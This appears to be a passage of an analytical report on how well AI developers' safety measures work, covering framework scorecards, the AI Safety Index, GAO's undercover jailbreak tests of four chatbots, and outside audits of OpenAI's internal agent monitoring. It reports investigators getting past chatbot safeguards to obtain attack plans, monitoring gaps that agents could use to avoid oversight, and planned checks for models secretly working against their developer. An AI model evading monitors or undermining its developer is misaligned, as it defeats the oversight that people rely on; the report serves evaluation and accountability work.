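These percentages are labels for ratings, like the maturity levels that American inspectors average for federal agencies. Suppose one company scores 50% ("moderately addressed") on two equally weighted criteria, while another scores 90% and 10%. Both average 50%. If the researchers had set "moderately addressed" at 40% instead, the first company would have averaged ten points less than the second with the same framework. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore means very little, but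 the gap between Anthropic and Cohere is too large to dismiss for this reason.

The scores on individual criteria are more useful than the averages, and the researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each one. Several criteria concern evidence that safety measures are good enough:

| What the criterion looks for | Result |
|---|---|
| Proof that security against theft of the model is sufficient | Amazon scored 50%; eight companies scored 10% or less |
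| Proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | Six companies shared the top score of 25% |
| Evidence that measures against loss of control are sufficient | OpenAI scored 50%; the other eleven scored 10% or less |
| A numerical target for safeguards against misuse | No company scored above 10% |
| Outside verification that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI and G42 scored 25%, and both leave it optional |
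| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All twelve scored 0% |
| A role for internal auditors | Seven companies scored 0% |

Amazon received its 50% score for using mathematical proofs to check some of its security software. Companies can't prove in this way that a model will refuse to help a poisoner, so they have to rely on tests. Several frameworks include commitments to run tests. Anthropic, for instance, commits to stress-testing its safeguards against misuse. But the researchers found no argument, made in advance, that safeguards that pass the tests will keep the risk at an acceptable level.

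Such an argument is hard to check without numerical targets, because no test result would clearly count as a failure. The researchers give a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of a target. Without one, a company could decide that a measured rate of 4% was sufficient, then decide the same about 8% a year later. Auditors found the same problem in government cybersecurity programmes that had goals but no thresholds.

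A company also needs to say what it will do if it misses a target. One criterion was a commitment to stop development when a company can't achieve the protection it requires, and the best four companies scored 50% on it. OpenAI promises to halt further development of models at its "critical" level of capability, but doesn't say in its framework whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI says only that it "may temporarily" shut a system down.

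Internal auditors are employees who check, independently of the teams involved, whether a company follows its own rules. They could catch a broken promise before the company releases a product. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The seven scores of 0% show only that seven frameworks give internal auditors no role, and those companies may still have them.

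The researchers acknowledge that throughout the study, a careful company that publishes little will score badly, while a careless one can score well by making detailed promises. They also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could get credit for a danger threshold set far too high.

The study's results call for caution for two smaller reasons. It assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

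### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from published documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

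| Company | Score | Overall grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The four companies that didn't answer the survey ranked lowest in the index. Companies that neglect safety may be less willing to answer questions about it, or the experts may have graded these companies lower because they had less evidence. One of the index's 37 indicators also rewards companies for taking part in the survey, so a company that doesn't respond scores lower on that indicator even if its safety measures are excellent. The index gives no way to tell these explanations apart.

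Another indicator covers whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and another covers its lobbying on AI regulation. These may reflect the company's attitude, but they aren't evidence that its filters stop anyone.

Small differences are no more reliable here than in the study of frameworks. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing a C+ by only 0.02 points. If all seven experts and all six areas count equally, three experts each grading OpenAI one step higher in one area would have raised its score by 3 × 0.3 ÷ (7 × 6), or about 0.02, roughly enough to reverse the fall.

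Of the areas the institute graded, risk assessment comes closest to measuring whether safety measures work. Experts judged tests that companies had carried out rather than tests they had promised. The indicators include trials of human uplift, testing by outsiders before release, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+. Because the grades reflect the quality of the testing, a company that ran a rigorous trial and found that its safeguards barely worked would deserve a better grade than one that ran no trial, although its product might be no safer.

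Monitoring inside companies falls under "existential safety", the area with the worst results. Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a D+, and six companies failed. The experts questioned the industry's reliance on reading models' reasoning and internal states, because "detection is not prevention". They are right that a monitor prevents nothing unless someone acts on its alerts, but an alert can also pause the work automatically, as one kind now does at OpenAI. A useful grade for monitoring would therefore depend on measured recall and response times, which no company publishes in full.

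The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. After such a change, failing a safety test no longer commits a company to stop. The company may still have sound reasons for the change, since pausing alone might only let a less careful rival take the lead.

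Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly valid, because Mistral's models are open-weight and it can't monitor them after release. But this doesn't fully explain the result, since Z.ai also publishes open models and came four places higher. A company can also test open models before release and publish a safety framework.

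Both sets of scores largely measure what companies disclose. A regulator can use them to see what a company has promised, and an investor can use them to see which promises have disappeared. A reviewer has to try to get past safeguards to find out whether they stop someone.

### Undercover tests of four chatbots

GAO, which normally reviews government programmes such as the national cybersecurity strategy, tested four commercial chatbots in spring 2026 without telling the companies. It released the results on 18 November.

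The investigators chose Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT based on surveys and web traffic. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They tested each chatbot once. All four refused some requests or showed other signs of active safeguards, but the investigators got past those safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

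GAO investigators checked the chatbots' attack plans through research, site visits and consultations with experts, and concluded that the plans were largely viable. However, they changed some steps for safety and didn't test every instruction, and some of the chatbots' answers contained errors such as inaccurate maps, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

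Unlike most tests that developers arrange, an undercover test covers everything a real user would meet, including the filters, the account rules and the staff who review suspicious conversations, and the company can't prepare for it. The results therefore included the companies' reactions. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safety measures or errors. Deleting an answer that a person has already read and could have copied does little to stop an attack, so it would have been useful to report the time between a dangerous request and the suspension of the account.

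GAO didn't reveal which chatbot produced which results, and it withheld its prompts and methods so that nobody could copy them. This is sensible, but outsiders can't repeat the tests or check how much help each chatbot gave.

### What one test per chatbot can show

If a tester gets this kind of information from a chatbot even once, the chatbot's safeguards don't reliably stop a determined person from getting it. The companies hardly claim that they do. Anthropic told GAO that it doesn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

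The tests can't show how often the safeguards fail. After one success in one test of a chatbot, the usual 95% confidence interval for the investigators' chance of success runs from 2.5% to 100%. If the chance were the same for all four chatbots and both scenarios, four successes in four tests would narrow the interval to about 40% to 100%. That assumption is doubtful, because FAR.AI found large differences between the same four companies' models.

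Even a precise rate would apply only to people like GAO's investigators, who had up to 12 hours and drew on outside sources and their own experience. GAO said the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Anthropic raised three of these problems in its reply, saying that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance, and couldn't support comparisons between chatbots. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with all three. Even with more trials, comparisons would be unsound if each chatbot faced only one scenario, because a chatbot that did badly might just have had a scenario that was easier for an attacker. FAR.AI avoided this problem in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* by testing four models under identical conditions.

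Anthropic also asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage, known as uplift, over an ordinary internet search. This matters more than the number of trials, because if the investigators could have written equally good plans as quickly with a search engine, better chatbot safeguards would prevent very little. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

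A few dozen teams could be enough for such a comparison. Suppose half of all teams with only a search engine would finish a usable plan within 12 hours, compared with 90% of teams that also had a chatbot. Researchers would need about 17 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula for comparing two rates. That is 34 tests instead of four, or about 400 hours of work if each team used its full 12 hours. Detecting a smaller advantage would take many more tests. The organisers would also have to recruit 34 teams to plan attacks and keep all the results secret. These difficulties are a better reason than cost for GAO's reluctance.

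OpenAI objected that GAO hadn't consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what came from investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that its purpose was to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. That purpose explains why GAO let its investigators use other sources, as a real attacker would, but not how much of each plan depended on the chatbot. GAO concluded that it could have caused grave harm if it had carried out the plans, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). That may be correct, but without a comparison group, the test can't show how much of that harm AI would have added.

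### Tests of models that have since changed

The companies also said that GAO had tested old versions. Google said its newer models had better safeguards, and SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said it had improved every layer of its technology. GAO's audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and it published the results about half a year after the tests. Developers released several new models in that time, and a government audit that takes ten months will usually describe models that are already being replaced.

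As evidence of improvement, OpenAI gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 of the responses that GAO had reviewed. The newer model generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives, IBTimes UK reports. OpenAI ran this check itself, using requests that the investigators had written for an older model. The investigators could change their approach when the older model refused, but a replay of their requests can't adapt to the newer model's refusals. The check supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra resists the old requests, but an investigator with another 12 hours might still succeed.

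GAO could make a fairer check by repeating its tests on the new models with the same time limit and equally experienced investigators. If the investigators then needed 40 hours instead of 12, or failed altogether, that would be good evidence of improvement.

GAO could also help the companies by privately giving them more details about its tests. Anthropic asked for enough information to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Sharing the details would probably lead to quicker fixes, but it would also let developers tune their filters to the specific requests GAO used, so GAO would have to withhold some or write new ones for the next test.

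### Inside OpenAI

Some evidence exists only inside a company. For example, outsiders cannot tell from a chatbot's answers what share of the developer's own agents are monitored, or whether those agents could switch the monitor off.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses agents could have used to avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators haven't checked. OpenAI received the full report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose any removals.

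CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers also estimated that about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring. If the monitor caught 90% of the harmful actions in that traffic, and harmful actions were spread evenly across all traffic, it would have caught between 68% and 85% of them overall. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the researchers' visit, so the estimate describes an earlier version. The range is wide even though the researchers had access to internal code and staff, but reviewers working only from published documents could not have produced such an estimate.

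On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for longer reviews with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Depending on the review, the assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the staff responsible. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. It has divided this into four claims:

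- Training did not reward models for undermining their developer.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are a better basis for an audit than a general question such as whether OpenAI is safe, because evidence could refute each one. They also depend on one another. If the reasoning behind an attempt were hard to detect, a record with no attempts would be weak evidence that none had happened, and clean test results would be weak evidence for the same reason. Apollo therefore needs to estimate the detection rate, for example from planted cases, before it can put much weight on an absence of incidents.

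The terms of publication are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It can't publish information based only on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so readers will at least know where the evidence has gaps.

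thezvi welcomes the agreements and thinks the four organisations are good choices, but points out that they fall short of an earlier promise. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would accept evaluators with the same access as employees. The agreements give access to "some of the same internal resources". This matters because a company that selects the records can steer an audit without telling a single lie. OpenAI had already set the dates that METR could examine after the Hugging Face break-in.

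### How much confidence an audit deserves

Audits that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show the difference. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. Each higher level requires stronger evidence and relies less on the company's word. At level 4, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

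Suppose a developer says it monitors 99% of its agents' actions. An auditor with two weeks could read the monitoring code and check a sample of logs provided by the developer, but would probably miss any computers the developer had left off its list. A more demanding audit would compare the logs with records from a separate source, such as electricity use or network traffic, and look for computers that appear in only one set. Continuous checks would also catch a developer that switched monitoring off the day after the auditors left.

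The assurance levels measure the strength of the audit, not the safety of the company. A level 4 audit could show with little doubt that a developer's safeguards are poor. A company that advertised its assurance level without the audit's findings would be using an output metric, like an agency that reports how many exercises it held.

The summer pilot at OpenAI was closer to the bottom of this scale. It lasted three weeks, and the evaluators used OpenAI-issued devices and left without verifying the repairs. Apollo's four months should allow deeper work, but a project with an end date still falls short of continuous checking.

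More demanding audits have drawbacks. Outsiders with deep access could leak a company's secrets or give thieves another route to the model's weights. Few people have the expertise auditors need, and those best able to judge monitoring systems often work for the companies that build them or hope to. Companies are likely to accept strong audits mainly when customers, insurers or the law require them.

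### What laws and commitments require

Three sets of rules now call for frontier developers to provide some evidence that their safety measures work. The rules differ in who sees the evidence and what happens if it is weak.

A frontier developer can demonstrate compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing the accompanying code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. The code covers effectiveness in more depth than the other rules do. It calls for developers to consider whether their safety measures work as planned, whether people can get round them, and whether they are likely to become less effective. Developers also have to define measurable tiers of risk and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, but each proposes its own tiers and reasons.

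California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they review the adequacy of their safety measures before releasing a model and how they use outsiders to assess how well those measures work. The law doesn't set a minimum for either. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but what would count as a violation is legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

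Penalizing companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones. A jailbreak success rate of 1.5% would break a promise to stay below 1%, but a developer that promised only "appropriate safeguards" could defend almost any rate. Specific commitments can disappear even without such a penalty. xAI's draft framework included numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, omitted them. By then Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

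The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

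| | What the company has to show | Who sees the evidence | Numerical pass mark for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | That it has assessed its safety measures and that the remaining risk is acceptable | The EU's AI Office | None |
| California's SB 53 | How it reviews its safety measures and uses outside assessors | The public, through the published framework | None |
| White House accord | That it has a safety team and an outside auditor | The auditor | None |

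None of the three defines a common metric, such as an attack success rate under stated conditions or a minimum recall for monitors. Two developers could therefore comply with the same rule even if one's safeguards failed ten times as often as the other's.

Lawmakers have some reason to avoid setting numerical limits. A limit of 1% on attack success would mean little unless the law also specified how to run the test, and attackers would soon find methods that the law hadn't anticipated. Lawmakers could instead require each developer to publish its own numerical target and test method before testing, and then report the result whatever it is. Regulators could tighten the targets as methods improved, and outsiders could see which developers had missed theirs.

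A more immediate problem is that the accord requires companies to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due in January. Until the standards are issued, auditors can check whether a company's claims are true, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI, but they have no common standard for deciding whether its controls are good enough. The standards could supply one, but if they require only that certain controls exist, an auditor could confirm that a company has a monitor without having to find out how much the monitor misses.
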